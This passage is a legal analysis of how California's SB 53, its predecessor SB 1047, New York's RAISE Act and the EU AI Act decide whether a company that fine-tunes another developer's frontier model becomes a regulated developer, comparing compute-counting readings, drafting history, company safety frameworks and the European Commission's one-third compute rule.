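The purpose of each provision is a better guide to which changes it covers than the adjective it uses. The compute count measures training, while the transparency report gives the public current information about a model. A sensible test for a "substantially modified version" is therefore whether the old report would mislead a reader. Fine-tuning that slightly improves a model's prose would count toward the compute total but would not require a new report. If the fine-tuning gave the model a new type of output or clearly greater ability in biology, the developer should publish a new report.

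AB 2013's definition of a developer, reproduced in Emerging Technology Observatory's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, includes anyone who "substantially modifies" an AI system or service for public use. Pillsbury's *California Legislature Passes Generative AI Training Data Transparency Bill* concludes that a service provider that retrains or fine-tunes an existing model could be covered. The Legislature thus knew how to place duties directly on a modifier, but SB 53's definition of a frontier developer has no such wording. This somewhat favors counting only the modifier's own compute when deciding whether it is a frontier developer.

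The comparison has limits, because AB 2013 has no compute threshold and applies to systems and services as well as models. One of its definitions even helps the whole-history reading a little. It treats fine-tuning as part of training, which supports the view that a company that fine-tunes someone else's model "has trained" it. (AB 2013's own future is uncertain. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, describes a federal lawsuit in which xAI argues that the law compels speech and exposes trade secrets.)

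### The companies' own tests

SB 53 lets companies decide much of what "substantially modified" means. Each large frontier developer must describe in its framework how it determines when its models are "substantially modified enough" to need a new report. A company that breaks its own framework can face a civil penalty, so a precise test exposes it to more legal risk than a vague one.

Fortune (2026) reported in February that a watchdog group had accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI replied that it believed it had complied and that the wording of its Preparedness Framework, its main policy on severe risks, was ambiguous.

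On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) announced a separate document for meeting its legal obligations, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Under this framework, OpenAI updates its report on a model if it has reason to believe that its grounds for accepting the model's risks have been "materially undermined", for example by further training that materially changes the model's capabilities. OpenAI also considers every six months whether to update the reports on its most capable models. It regards an update as unnecessary if capabilities have not materially changed, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is similarly safe or safer.

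These criteria are reasonable, but the framework applies the main test only to models covered by the European act and has no separate test for California's phrase. California requires the report before or at the same time as deployment, so a review up to six months later could come too late. SB 53 also has no exception for a model that the developer will soon replace. The framework's only provision for all the models it covers is that OpenAI may run lighter evaluations when it releases an updated model. OpenAI follows California more closely on changes to the framework itself, promising to publish material updates and their justifications within 30 days.

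xAI's December 2025 framework claimed compliance with SB 53 but gave no test for a substantially modified model. Its replacement, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, provides for a full risk assessment at least once a year. Smaller evaluations may follow the release of an updated model, a serious incident, a riskier use of the model or a change in the grounds for accepting its risks. These events tell xAI when to consider testing a model again. They don't tell a reader when a modified Grok needs a new Californian report.

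The December document also includes xAI's disclosure under AB 2013, which gives September 2024 as the approximate start of training for Grok 3, Grok 4, Grok Code Fast 1 and Grok 4 Fast. One plausible explanation for the shared date is that all four models came from the same original training run. If so, all the computing power used in that run counts toward each model's total, however little training came afterwards.

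Anthropic's *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) describes a framework that covers risk categories, capability tiers, safeguards, security and incident response. The announcement gives no test for modified models. It repeats Anthropic's proposal for a federal law that would require developers to update a model's system card, a document describing its testing and safeguards, "if models are substantially modified". Anthropic's earlier *The Need for Transparency in Frontier AI* used the words "substantially revised".

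Under its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, Meta bases its decisions on whether evaluations show that a model would substantially contribute to one of the threat scenarios it has identified, such as a chemical or biological attack. The results of testing a modified model would therefore matter more than the amount of further training.

Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that all five companies had published and updated fuller frameworks, but that these sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and clear decision authority. Both omissions matter for modified models because SB 53 gives no number for "substantially" either, so someone at the company has to decide what counts.

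### When a stranger modifies the model

Neil Chilson, a technology policy lawyer, saw a different problem in the phrase "substantially modified version". In his newsletter essay *More on SB 53*, written before the Legislature's final vote in 2025, he objected that the phrase didn't specify who made the modifications. An unrelated company might substantially change a published model without telling the original developer, who might be unable to identify the company or get the information for a report. Chilson thought the bill appeared to hold the original developer responsible anyway. He proposed adding a sentence stating that modifications by unaffiliated third parties create no new reporting duties for the original developer.

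The Legislature did not add the sentence, but the enacted text mostly resolves the point he raised. A frontier developer must publish the report "before, or concurrently with, deploying" the new version. The natural reading is that whichever developer deploys the version must report on it. A California Legislature analysis of the bill likewise describes the duty as one that a frontier developer must meet "before deploying" the model. To deploy a model is to make it available to a third party. If A publishes a model and B releases a modified version, A has not deployed B's version. A also could not publish a report before or during a release that it knew nothing about.

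The requirement for safety frameworks supports the same reading, since it concerns when a large developer's own models ("its frontier models") are substantially modified. Chilson's proposed sentence would still have made the law clearer, with little downside.

His objection has more force when the original developer hosts the modified version. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model on the developer's computers and use the result through the developer's service. The developer is making a modified version available to a third party and might have to produce a report if the change is substantial. SB 53 excludes making a model available for the "primary purpose of developing or evaluating" it, but a customer using the tuned model for actual work goes beyond that purpose. This developer at least knows that the modification exists and can test the result.

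Incident reporting raises a similar question. A developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to one or more of its frontier models", including unauthorized modification of a model's weights that results in death or injury. The act does not specify whether someone else's modified version of an open-weight model is still one of the original developer's models, or when a modification is "unauthorized" if the license allows anyone to make changes. But the 15-day reporting period starts when the developer discovers the incident, so it need not report incidents it doesn't know about.

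Chilson also argued that companies that fine-tune someone else's model have no duties under SB 53, because the definition of a developer depends on the compute that the person, "not someone else", has used. Before the final vote, a reader commented on the essay, quoting (i)(2) and asking why the original training run would not be included.

If Chilson is right about modifiers and the text protects original developers from his other concern, some modified frontier models will have no transparency report. In case 1, A doesn't have to publish a report on B's version because A doesn't deploy it. Under the split reading, B doesn't have to publish one either, no matter how much it changes the model, unless it is already a frontier developer.

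## What the drafting history shows

California's frontier AI bill before SB 53, SB 1047, went through four treatments of fine-tuning in 2024 and ended with a separate compute threshold for it. SB 53 has no such threshold, and its definition of a developer changed considerably during the summer of 2025. These changes are evidence of what the final wording means, although some support more than one reading.

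### The federal starting point

Executive Order 14110 required companies to report to the federal government on models above a compute threshold. Its provisional threshold covered any model that "was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26" operations. The order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted or who had to have done the training.

The order's drafters knew about fine-tuning. In a different section, they told the Department of Commerce to study the risks of people fine-tuning models whose weights were widely available. Leaving fine-tuning out of the compute test had little practical effect in October 2023, when it usually added about 1 percent to a model's training compute. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

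State Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53, used the same figure in SB 1047, as Morgan Lewis' *California's SB 1047 Would Impose New Safety Requirements for Developers* (2024) notes. He also kept the order's wording about a model that "was trained", which doesn't specify who trained it. SB 1047 would have imposed much heavier duties than the order, including safety measures before training began, so it had to be clearer about who was responsible for a modified model.

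### SB 1047's four tests for fine-tuning

Wiener introduced the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (California Legislature, 2024) on 7 February 2024. The bill placed its main duties on the developer of a "covered model" that was not a "derivative model". Any modified copy of another model counted as a derivative model, and only an "entirely independently trained" model clearly did not. The definition of a developer also excluded "an application developer using sourced models".

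This protected people who fine-tuned other companies' models, but it set no limit on how much computing power they could add. In case 3, B adds 1.2 × 10^26 operations to a model that A trained with 5 × 10^25. B's model would still have been a derivative, because B started from A's model. A company could therefore have avoided the main duties on a very large training run by starting from somebody else's small model. The developer of a covered model also had to plan for what others might do with it. The safety protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would not enable a derivative with a hazardous capability, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harm.

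The 5 June version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) added a limit, under which a model stopped being a derivative if its fine-tuning used more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original. B's share is 240 percent in case 3 and 0.005 percent in case 1, so the test separated a major retraining from a minor adjustment. The European Commission later chose a different fraction.

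Setting the limit as a fraction of the original model's training compute has two drawbacks. The modifier must know that figure, which many developers don't disclose. The limit also rises with the original model's compute. For a model trained with 10^27 operations, a modifier could have added 2.5 × 10^26, well over twice the amount that brought a new model under the bill, and the result would still have counted as only a derivative.

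The same amendment narrowed the definition of a covered model. Earlier drafts had included models trained with fewer than 10^26 operations if they performed about as well as models above that threshold. The June version required more than 10^26 operations and a compute cost above $100 million, so coverage depended less on a model's capabilities and more on how much someone had spent on it. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the blogger thezvi considered this narrowing the change that severely weakened the bill.

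Two weeks later, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) replaced the fraction with a fixed amount. Anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations created a new covered model and became its developer. Below that amount, the result remained a derivative of the original. A company fine-tuning a model could now apply the test using only its own records, if it knew that the original was a covered model. But a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have been able to change the amount starting in 2027, so small developers could not be sure of staying below it.

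The August amendments added a cost condition that remained in the last version of the bill. As quoted in JD Supra's *Proposed California AI Law SB 1047*, the definition required at least 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning at a cost above $10 million. The bill implied a price of $100 million for 10^26 operations, so 3 × 10^25 operations would have cost about $30 million. The $10 million floor would have made no difference until compute became much cheaper or the state lowered the compute threshold.

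Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at one of the bill's sponsors, gave that second possibility as a reason for the change. He explained in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that no agency could alter the $10 million figure, so fine-tuning runs below it would never create duties. He also described an amendment on inherited compute. Because open models might have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before their release, a person would have no obligations "unless one fine-tunes oneself for the entire fine-tuning compute threshold amount". Future of Life Institute's *SB 1047 Media Advisory* (2024) similarly referred to 3 × 10^25 "additional operations".

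The final text probably contained a drafting error. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024), a fine-tuned copy counted as a derivative only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that would have excluded almost every existing fine-tuned model.

Here is how each draft would have treated B in the first three cases, assuming the cost conditions were met wherever the compute conditions were.

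| Draft of SB 1047 | Test for a fine-tuned model | Case 1: B adds 10^22 to 2 × 10^26 | Case 2: B adds 3 × 10^25 to 8 × 10^25 | Case 3: B adds 1.2 × 10^26 to 5 × 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February | Always a derivative | No main duties | No main duties | No main duties |
| 5 June | More than 25% of the original compute | No main duties | Unclear | Main duties |
| Late June | At least 3 × 10^25, starting from a covered model | No main duties | Unclear | Main duties |
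| August | The same, at a cost above $10 million | No main duties | Unclear | Main duties |

Case 2 is unclear because A's model is below 10^26. Under the 25 percent test, B's version would not have been a derivative. But B would have had the main duties only if its version was also a covered model, and the bill did not specify whether A's operations counted in deciding that. The fixed threshold didn't resolve this either, because it applied only to models that were already covered. Calvin's explanation suggests that only B's own compute counted, though he was discussing the threshold for fine-tuning.

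B in case 1 does not have the main duties under any of the drafts. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024, objecting in his veto message that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and did not account for how people used them. Lenient treatment of modifiers was not among his reasons.

### How SB 53's definition changed

By July 2025, SB 53's definition of a "large developer" included a rule for counting compute. The text that the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) considered on 16 July covered a person who had trained, or started training, a foundation model using more than 10^26 operations. The total included the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning "or other material modifications to a preceding foundation model".

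The July text supports the whole-history reading more than the enacted text does. Its only test was whether a person had trained a model using enough compute, and the counting rule was part of that test. If B fine-tuned A's model, B had arguably trained a model whose total compute included A's original run. The definition did not refer to the compute that B itself had used.

By 5 September, the drafters had created a separate definition of a frontier model and moved the counting rule into it. They had also limited the later modifications to those "the developer applies" and inserted a second "for" between the original run and the list of modifications. Finally, they had added the condition that a frontier developer "has used, or intends to use" enough compute on the model.

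The last change is the most important, because drafters who wanted only to create a new term for the model could have moved the counting rule and left the rest of the developer test alone. The second "for" is weaker evidence. It appeared along with "the developer applies", which suggests that the drafters meant those words to limit the later modifications and not the original run. Together, the changes fit the split reading well.

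However, the drafters may not have been thinking about modifiers when they made these changes. The September version introduced two levels of duties, so it needed new definitions anyway, and the added condition may concern only timing.

In its analysis of the September version, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) described a frontier developer as someone with "access to the level of compute required" who has already trained a frontier model or intends to train one. This makes the developer's own resources a second condition. A small company that fine-tunes a published model for a week does not have access to 10^26 operations in any ordinary sense. But "has access to" is a loose paraphrase of "has used", since a cloud provider has access to a lot of compute that it never uses for training. The committee did not discuss the counting rule or say whose compute it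 covered.

The committee also listed more than a dozen ways amendments had narrowed the bill since July to meet opponents' concerns. It would have been strange for the same amendments to place duties on everyone who fine-tuned a frontier model. The committee called the bill "much narrower" than SB 1047, under which B in case 1 would have had no main duties.

Statements by Wiener's office and the bill's supporters are also hard to reconcile with the whole-history reading, under which a few thousand dollars of fine-tuning could bring a company under the law. The Senate Rules Committee (2025) quoted his office as saying that SB 53 "only applies to AI companies that have trained a model with" 10^26 operations, and that these companies were spending hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Supporters told senators that the bill would impose no burden on smaller companies. The office's statement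 is imperfect evidence, because his office had evidently not updated it for the final version. It still said the Attorney General could adjust the bill's scope, a power that the September amendments had removed.

The history of the revenue test slightly favors the other side. In July, the Assembly committee added a requirement of more than $100 million in annual revenue so that the bill would not burden "smaller startups". If the bill had covered only companies that had paid for 10^26 operations themselves, few small startups would have needed that protection. But some startups raise enormous sums before they earn much revenue, and the committee may have had them in mind.

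Three trade associations, including the California Chamber of Commerce, complained in a letter about the September version that SB 53 didn't account for the "complexity of the AI value chain." They pointed out that downstream developers routinely fine-tune models in ways that could increase risk. They wanted the bill to make clear that a frontier developer's duties did not extend to models that unaffiliated parties had substantially modified. The Legislature passed the bill without this change, which is essentially the one Chilson proposed.

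The letter suggests that the associations read the bill as not covering modifiers. Many of their members build products on other companies' models. If the associations had thought the bill made every fine-tuner of a frontier model a frontier developer, they would have had a much stronger objection, but they didn't raise it. Their silence is modest evidence, because they may not have noticed the problem, and they were asking legislators to give downstream developers a clearer role.

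### What the missing threshold implies

SB 53 has no separate threshold for fine-tuning, although its drafters knew they could include one because Wiener's previous bill did. The omission has two plausible explanations.

A supporter of the whole-history reading can argue that the drafters no longer needed a separate threshold for fine-tuning. SB 1047 treated fine-tuning separately from the original training, but SB 53 adds the two together, so it already covers anyone whose modified model has a total above 10^26 operations. This argument is more believable than it would have been in 2024 because SB 53 imposes lighter duties. Publishing a contact address and a list of intended uses is a much smaller burden for a small company than building the shutdown capability that SB 1047 would have required.

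A supporter of the split or own-compute reading can argue that the drafters covered modifiers only if their own training passed the frontier developer threshold. SB 1047 treated anyone who fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations as a developer. On this view, SB 53 raised that amount to more than 10^26 by applying the ordinary threshold to everyone.

The second explanation is more convincing. It assumes only that the drafters preferred a simpler rule. The first implies that legislators went from exempting all fine-tuning below 3 × 10^25 operations to exempting none of it, in a bill they presented as narrower, and that nobody mentioned the change when the committee discussed who was covered. Under the first explanation, anyone modifying a model would also need to know how much compute the original developer had used, which is the problem Calvin said the 2024 amendment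 was meant to avoid.

SB 53's counting rule expressly includes the original training run in a modified model's total. SB 53 omits SB 1047's fine-tuning threshold, but this does not show that the original run is excluded, because that threshold measured the compute the modifier had added. The drafting history therefore favors the split reading over the own-compute reading on the model's status, and favors both over the whole-history reading on the modifier's status.

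It does not solve case 2, where neither A nor B has used 10^26 operations. SB 1047 left that case unclear through three drafts, so the drafters may never have noticed the gap.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the first version of the RAISE Act in June 2025, three months before California passed SB 53. That version defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million. A second category covered models made by applying "knowledge distillation" to a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million.

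The duties fell on a "large developer", a person who had trained at least one frontier model and had spent more than $100 million in total on compute for training frontier models. New York came close to adopting the split reading explicitly, because it separated the model's status from the developer's and based the developer's on its own spending. A company that spent $6 million distilling a frontier model would have produced another frontier model, but would not have become a large developer unless it had spent far more on other models.

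Governor Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on changes with legislators. The March 2026 amended version removed the $100 million cost test and the distillation category and adopted California's sentence on counting compute.

The governor presented the revised act as building on California's framework and creating a common standard. That purpose can explain why the cost test was removed, even if there was no decision to cover more modifiers. California's definition of a developer has its own condition about the compute a person "has used", which has much the same effect as the cost test but counts operations instead of dollars. The removal is therefore weak evidence that New York meant to make it irrelevant who paid for the compute.

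New York probably dropped the distillation clause mainly because California had no equivalent. Legislators may also have accepted that a distilled model would be covered only if its own training compute was high enough. They are less likely to have thought the clause redundant on the grounds that distillation could count as one of the "other material modifications" in the sentence New York took from California. That sentence refers to modifications of "a preceding foundation model," and distillation normally trains a second model. The old clause also covered distilled models that cost as little as $5 million to train. The new sentence does not produce that result unless the teacher's compute counts toward the student's total, which is a separate dispute about measurement.

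Illinois became the third state to take this approach with SB 315. That makes the question more important, but it is weak evidence of what California's legislators meant a year earlier.

### How much weight courts would give this history

The definitions in SB 53 are probably ambiguous enough for a court to consult their legislative history. California courts regularly consider committee analyses and successive versions of the same bill, because the Legislature as a whole had access to them. In *Kaufman & Broad Communities v. Performance Plastering* (2005), the Court of Appeal listed the kinds of document that qualify as legislative history. It excluded statements of the views of a bill's author or an interested party if they had not been shared with the whole Legislature.

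The best historical evidence is the change in SB 53's own definition between July and September, followed by the committee's description of who is a developer. Wiener's statement carries some weight because it appeared in the official analyses, but courts are cautious about treating a bill author's view as the Legislature's. Legislators also had the trade associations' letter, but a bill's opponents are not reliable guides to its meaning. Calvin's overview is the clearest statement about inherited compute, but a court might refuse to consider it because it came from a sponsor and concerned a different bill.

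SB 1047 is weaker evidence of legislative intent than its detail suggests. The California Supreme Court held in *Dyna-Med v. Fair Employment and Housing Commission* (1987) that unpassed bills have little value as evidence of that intent. SB 1047 passed both houses but never became law. In *Rich v. State Board of Optometry* (1965), the Court of Appeal gave much more weight to a provision that legislators had removed from the bill under review. That principle would help if legislators had removed a fine-tuning threshold from SB 53, but none of the versions discussed here had one.

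New York courts are somewhat more willing to consider legislative history. In *Riley v. County of Broome* (2000), the state's highest court called the text the best evidence of meaning but said courts should not ignore legislative history even when the words are clear. New York courts also generally presume that an amendment is meant to change the law. Because the cost test and the distillation clause were in the RAISE Act itself, their removal would matter more in New York than the loss of SB 1047's threshold would in California. A modifier in New York would have to explain why deleting an express test of its own spending left it no worse off, and its best answer would be to point to the condition about the compute it "has used".

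## How the European Union answers the same question

The European Commission has officially answered the question that the American statutes leave open. Since July 2025, it has held that a company that modifies someone else's model normally takes on a developer's duties only if the modification used more than a third as much compute as the original training. This rule is guidance, not law, but the Commission follows it when enforcing this part of the AI Act.

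### The gap in the AI Act

The AI Act places its duties on the "provider" of a general-purpose model. Under Article 3(3), a provider is roughly anyone who develops such a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name. The definition does not require a provider to start from scratch, so a start-up that trains a published model further and sells the result under its own brand could fit it.

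The Act begins with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain its articles. Recital 97 states that general-purpose models "may be modified or fine-tuned into new models", so whoever modifies a model can become the provider of a new one. Recital 109 adds that a modifier's duties "should be limited to that modification or fine-tuning". Neither recital contains a test for when a modified model becomes a new one.

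The Act's rule for counting compute resembles California's. Under Article 51(2), a model is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", and therefore systemic risk, if the "cumulative amount of computation used for its training" exceeds 10^25 operations. According to recital 111, the total covers work meant to improve the model before deployment, such as pre-training, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data. Paragraph (i)(2) of the California definition also lists kinds of work, but it refers to modifications that "the developer applies", while recital 111 doesn't specify who does the work.

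### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), issued on 18 July, begin with a general test. A modifier becomes a provider only if its work leads to "a significant change in the model's generality, capabilities, or systemic risk". The Commission took the idea from EU product law, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type.

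Because a modifier may find that test hard to apply, the Commission added a numerical threshold as an "indicative criterion". The modifier is a provider if its modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. In the earlier notation, B becomes a provider if C(B) > C(A)/3. When only A and B have trained the model, this is equivalent to C(B) > T/4, meaning that B used more than a quarter of the total training compute.

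The one-third figure is a guide to the general test, not a replacement for it. CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a law firm's guide, calls significant change the "core materiality test" and the one-third figure a "rule of thumb". If a small amount of fine-tuning gave a model a dangerous new ability, the Commission could still treat the modifier as a provider. A modifier who used more than one third could argue that nothing significant had changed. The European Commission states the rule more flatly in its published answers to common questions, writing that modifiers become providers "only in exceptional circumstances" and giving the one-third figure as the test. Neither document binds the Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what the Act means.

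The Commission chose a fraction because the compute needed for a given modification depends on the size of the model. Training compute is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, P, multiplied by the number of training examples, D. If B trains A's model on new data, P is the same for both companies and cancels out:

C(B)/C(A) ≈ (P × D(B)) / (P × D(A)) = D(B)/D(A)

The one-third rule therefore roughly asks whether B used more than a third as much data as A. A fixed amount of compute would treat B more strictly for using the same data on a larger model. (The comparison works less well for reinforcement learning, in which the model also uses compute to produce its attempts.)

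The Commission expects a modification of this size to matter because regulators and businesses that use the model would need new information about it, and because the modifier would probably have used enough new data to raise copyright questions. It also expects that, if the original model had systemic risk, its provider could not reasonably have foreseen how such a large modification would change that risk. The Commission does not support these expectations with measurements showing that changes become significant at a third rather than at a tenth or a half.

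If a modifier cannot be expected to know how much compute the original developer used and cannot estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed amount. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of 10^25, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations. For any other general-purpose model, it is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22, because the Commission uses 10^23 as its indicative threshold for a general-purpose model.

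These fixed amounts are usually the lowest limits that the fraction could produce, so a modifier that can't work out the original figure faces the strictest limit. If A disclosed that it used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model, B could add up to about 6.7 × 10^25 before passing one third. If B couldn't know or estimate A's figure, its limit would be about 3.3 × 10^24, one twentieth as much.

The one-third rule does not apply to an original provider's own later training. The Commission treats the large pre-training run as the start of a model's life and counts any later development by the provider, or on its behalf, as part of the same model. The provider could double the compute in its own model after release without creating a new one. It would still have to keep its documentation up to date and monitor whether the model's total compute passed 10^25 FLOP.

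The same training can count as an update if the original provider does it but create a new model if another company does it. It is less clear who has modified a model when a customer fine-tunes it through the original provider's service. The Commission would decide such cases individually and suggests that control over the model's weights may be an important factor.

### What a modifier has to do

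For most general-purpose models, a modifier that becomes a provider has fairly light duties. Its technical documentation need only cover the modification, and its copyright policy and public summary of training content need only cover the data it added. A modifier based outside the EU must also appoint a representative there.

The duties are much heavier if the original model had systemic risk. Once B becomes the provider of a modified version, the Commission presumes that this version has high-impact capabilities too. B must notify the Commission and take on all the other duties of a systemic-risk provider.

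The guidelines limit the documentation and copyright duties to the modification, but they set no such limit on these duties. The Commission would probably expect B to assess the whole modified model. A dangerous ability might depend on both A's training and B's, so B could hardly assess the risk of its changes alone. B could still argue that recital 109 limits these duties to the modification, since the recital refers to providers' obligations in general.

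If B stays below one third and causes no significant change, it is not a provider, even if A's model has systemic risk. The Commission treats only larger modifications as unforeseeable, which implies that A should allow for smaller ones in its own risk assessment. California does not expect this of a small original developer, which need not publish a risk assessment.

### What changed after the April 2025 draft

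The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, had proposed a different rule three months earlier. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines* used fixed amounts of compute and included a separate test for modifications that took a model over the 10^25 threshold.

| Situation | April 2025 draft | July 2025 guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| B modifies a general-purpose model without systemic risk | B is a provider above about 3 × 10^21 operations | B is a provider above a third of A's compute |
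| B modifies a model with systemic risk | B has systemic-risk duties above about 3 × 10^24 operations | B has systemic-risk duties above a third of A's compute |
| B takes a model from below 10^25 to above it | B has systemic-risk duties if it knows, or should know, A's compute | No separate test |
| A trains its own model further | A new model above the same fixed amounts | The same model, whatever the amount |

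The July version raised the amount of compute a modifier could usually add without becoming a provider. Training a general-purpose model normally takes at least 10^23 operations, so a third of its compute is at least ten times the draft's lower amount. For a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the limit rose from about 3 × 10^24 to 6.7 × 10^25. This probably affected few companies, since the AI Office thought few or no modifications of systemic-risk models reached even the lower limit.

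The European Union replaced a fixed threshold with a fraction of the computing power used to train the original model. Modifiers in Europe therefore need to know how much computing power the original developer used, a problem that California largely removed when it switched from a fraction to a fixed amount while drafting SB 1047.

The test that the Commission dropped is the closest European parallel to case 2. It added A's compute to B's and gave B systemic-risk duties if the total passed 10^25. The AI Office reasoned that A would not have had to assess the systemic risks of a model below the threshold, so without this test nobody would have assessed those of the finished model. If A's model was already above the threshold, only B's own compute counted.

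A California rule built the same way would make B responsible in case 2, where B's training takes the model past 10^26, but not in case 1, where A had already passed that mark and B added very little. None of the three readings of SB 53 gives both results.

The Commission gave no reason in the July guidelines for dropping the test, and its removal left a gap. Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10^24 operations and B adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, above the European threshold, but B's addition equals only 22 percent of A's compute. B would have had systemic-risk duties under the draft if it knew A's figure, but under the guidelines it is not a provider unless the Commission finds a significant change on other grounds.

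If A instead stops at 8 × 10^24 and B adds 3 × 10^24, the total is the same, but B has added 37.5 percent of A's compute and is a provider. The guidelines' annex on counting compute includes what was used to train any weights a developer starts from, so B's model also counts as one with systemic risk. The EU therefore uses the total compute to classify the model and B's addition to decide whether B is responsible for it. The split reading works the same way, except that it compares B's addition with a fixed threshold of 10^26 instead of with A's compute.

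### The four cases under the European rule

Every original model in the four California cases was trained with more than 10^25 operations, so B would have systemic-risk duties in Europe whenever it became a provider. The table is based on the assumptions that the models are on the EU market and that the one-third figure determines whether B becomes a provider.

| Case | Added compute as a share of the original | European result | California readings with the same result for B |
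|---|---|---|---|
| 1. A spends 2 × 10^26; B adds 10^22 | 0.005% | B is not a provider | Own-compute and split |
| 2. A spends 8 × 10^25; B adds 3 × 10^25 | 37.5% | B is a provider | Whole-history |
| 3. A spends 5 × 10^25; B adds 1.2 × 10^26 | 240% | B is a provider | All three |
| 4. A spends 2 × 10^26, then adds 5 × 10^25 itself | 25% | A remains the provider of the same model | B is not involved |

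The European rule gives a different result from the whole-history reading in case 1 and from the other two readings in case 2. The fallback amounts would not change any of these results. In case 2, however, B's share is only slightly above one third. If A had used 9 × 10^25 operations, B's share would be exactly one third, which is not enough to make B a provider. An error of about 12 percent in estimating A's compute could therefore change B's status.

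In case 4, A is responsible under all the California readings and the European rule. California may require a new transparency report if A has substantially modified its model, while Europe requires A to update its existing documentation.

The European rule can also be more lenient than every California reading. Suppose A trains a model with 9 × 10^26 operations and B modifies it with another 1.5 × 10^26. B is a frontier developer on all three California readings because it used more than 10^26 operations itself. Under the European rule, B falls below the one-third threshold because it added only about 17 percent of A's compute.

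### Objections to a relative test

This last example shows the main weakness of using a fraction, which is that the limit rises with the original model's compute, as with SB 1047's 25 percent test. A large training run doesn't become less risky because an earlier one was larger. The Commission's argument about equal treatment explains why a fraction is a reasonable measure of how much a model has changed, but a fraction is a less convincing measure of how dangerous the result might be. The Commission can still use the general test to reach a company that stays below one third, but that company would have had little warning that the rules applied to it.

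When the original developer has kept its compute secret, the fallback gives a modifier a figure to use. But a modifier that can make an estimate, even a poor one, is not entitled to the fallback. Two careful companies could therefore estimate the same original model's compute differently and reach opposite conclusions about identical modifications.

The guidelines' section on modifiers has no rule for adding up successive modifications. Suppose B adds compute equal to 20 percent of A's in March and again in September. Each round is below one third, but together they exceed it. The Commission could reasonably treat both rounds as one modification, especially if B had planned them together, because otherwise B could avoid the rule by dividing its training into stages.

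That answer does not work when the modifiers are unrelated. If each company starts from the previous company's version and adds just under a third of that version's compute, three modifications can raise the total from 8 × 10^25 to almost 1.9 × 10^26. The guidelines do not specify which version in such a chain is "the original model". If it is the version each company started from, no company has passed one third. If it is always A's model, the later modifiers would pass one third, but they might not know how much compute A had used.

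The Commission accepts that its approach may need to change. It calls the criterion "primarily forward-looking" because few modifications met it in 2025, and it expects more to meet it as modifiers use more compute. For now, a chain of three such large modifications is mostly theoretical.

### "Substantial modification" is a different test

The AI Act applies the term "substantial modification" to high-risk AI systems, such as tools that screen job applicants, and does not use compute to decide whether a change qualifies. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a report by the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a change is usually judged against the system's conformity assessment, the check it undergoes before it goes on the market. In one of the report's examples, a retailer buys a tool for ranking job applicants, then uses it to assess employees for promotion and adds new data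 and video analysis. This is probably a substantial modification, and the retailer may become the provider of the changed system. A company can also become the provider of a high-risk system without making any technical change, if it uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose. CERRE notes that this framework suits general-purpose systems poorly because they have no initial assessment to compare against. The Commission was still preparing guidelines on the subject in June 2026, and the main high-risk duties will not apply until December 2027 or August 2028, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act News*.

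### Enforcement since August 2026

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026, the month its enforcement powers took effect. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August.

Mondaq describes two groups of requests. One concerned safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training content or taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. As Mondaq describes them, neither group dealt specifically with modified models. But a company that had only fine-tuned someone else's model might reply to a request in the second group that it was not a provider and owed no summary.

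The Commission does not appear to have revised the one-third rule since July 2025, but it has promised to review its general-purpose guidelines when practical experience or changes in technology make that necessary. The Mondaq update on high-risk systems dates those guidelines to 18 July 2026, which is probably a typo for 2025.

### What an American court could take from the European rule

A California court could not adopt the one-third rule as an interpretation of SB 53. The Commission was explaining a different law, and its guidance doesn't bind even European courts. SB 53 also has no wording that a court could interpret to mean one-third. California legislators considered a similar fraction in SB 1047 but abandoned it, and SB 53 uses a fixed amount.

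The Commission issued its guidelines two days after the Assembly committee considered the July version of SB 53 and about two months before the Legislature passed the bill. California's drafters could have known about the European rule when they added the condition about compute a developer "has used", but a court would need more than these dates to conclude that they had it in mind.

The European rule is more useful as an example of how such a law can work. When B's share is small, the rule counts A's compute toward B's model without holding B responsible for the total. A supporter of the whole-history reading might argue that this combination makes no sense. The European example supports the view that the split reading is workable, though it does not prove that California chose it.

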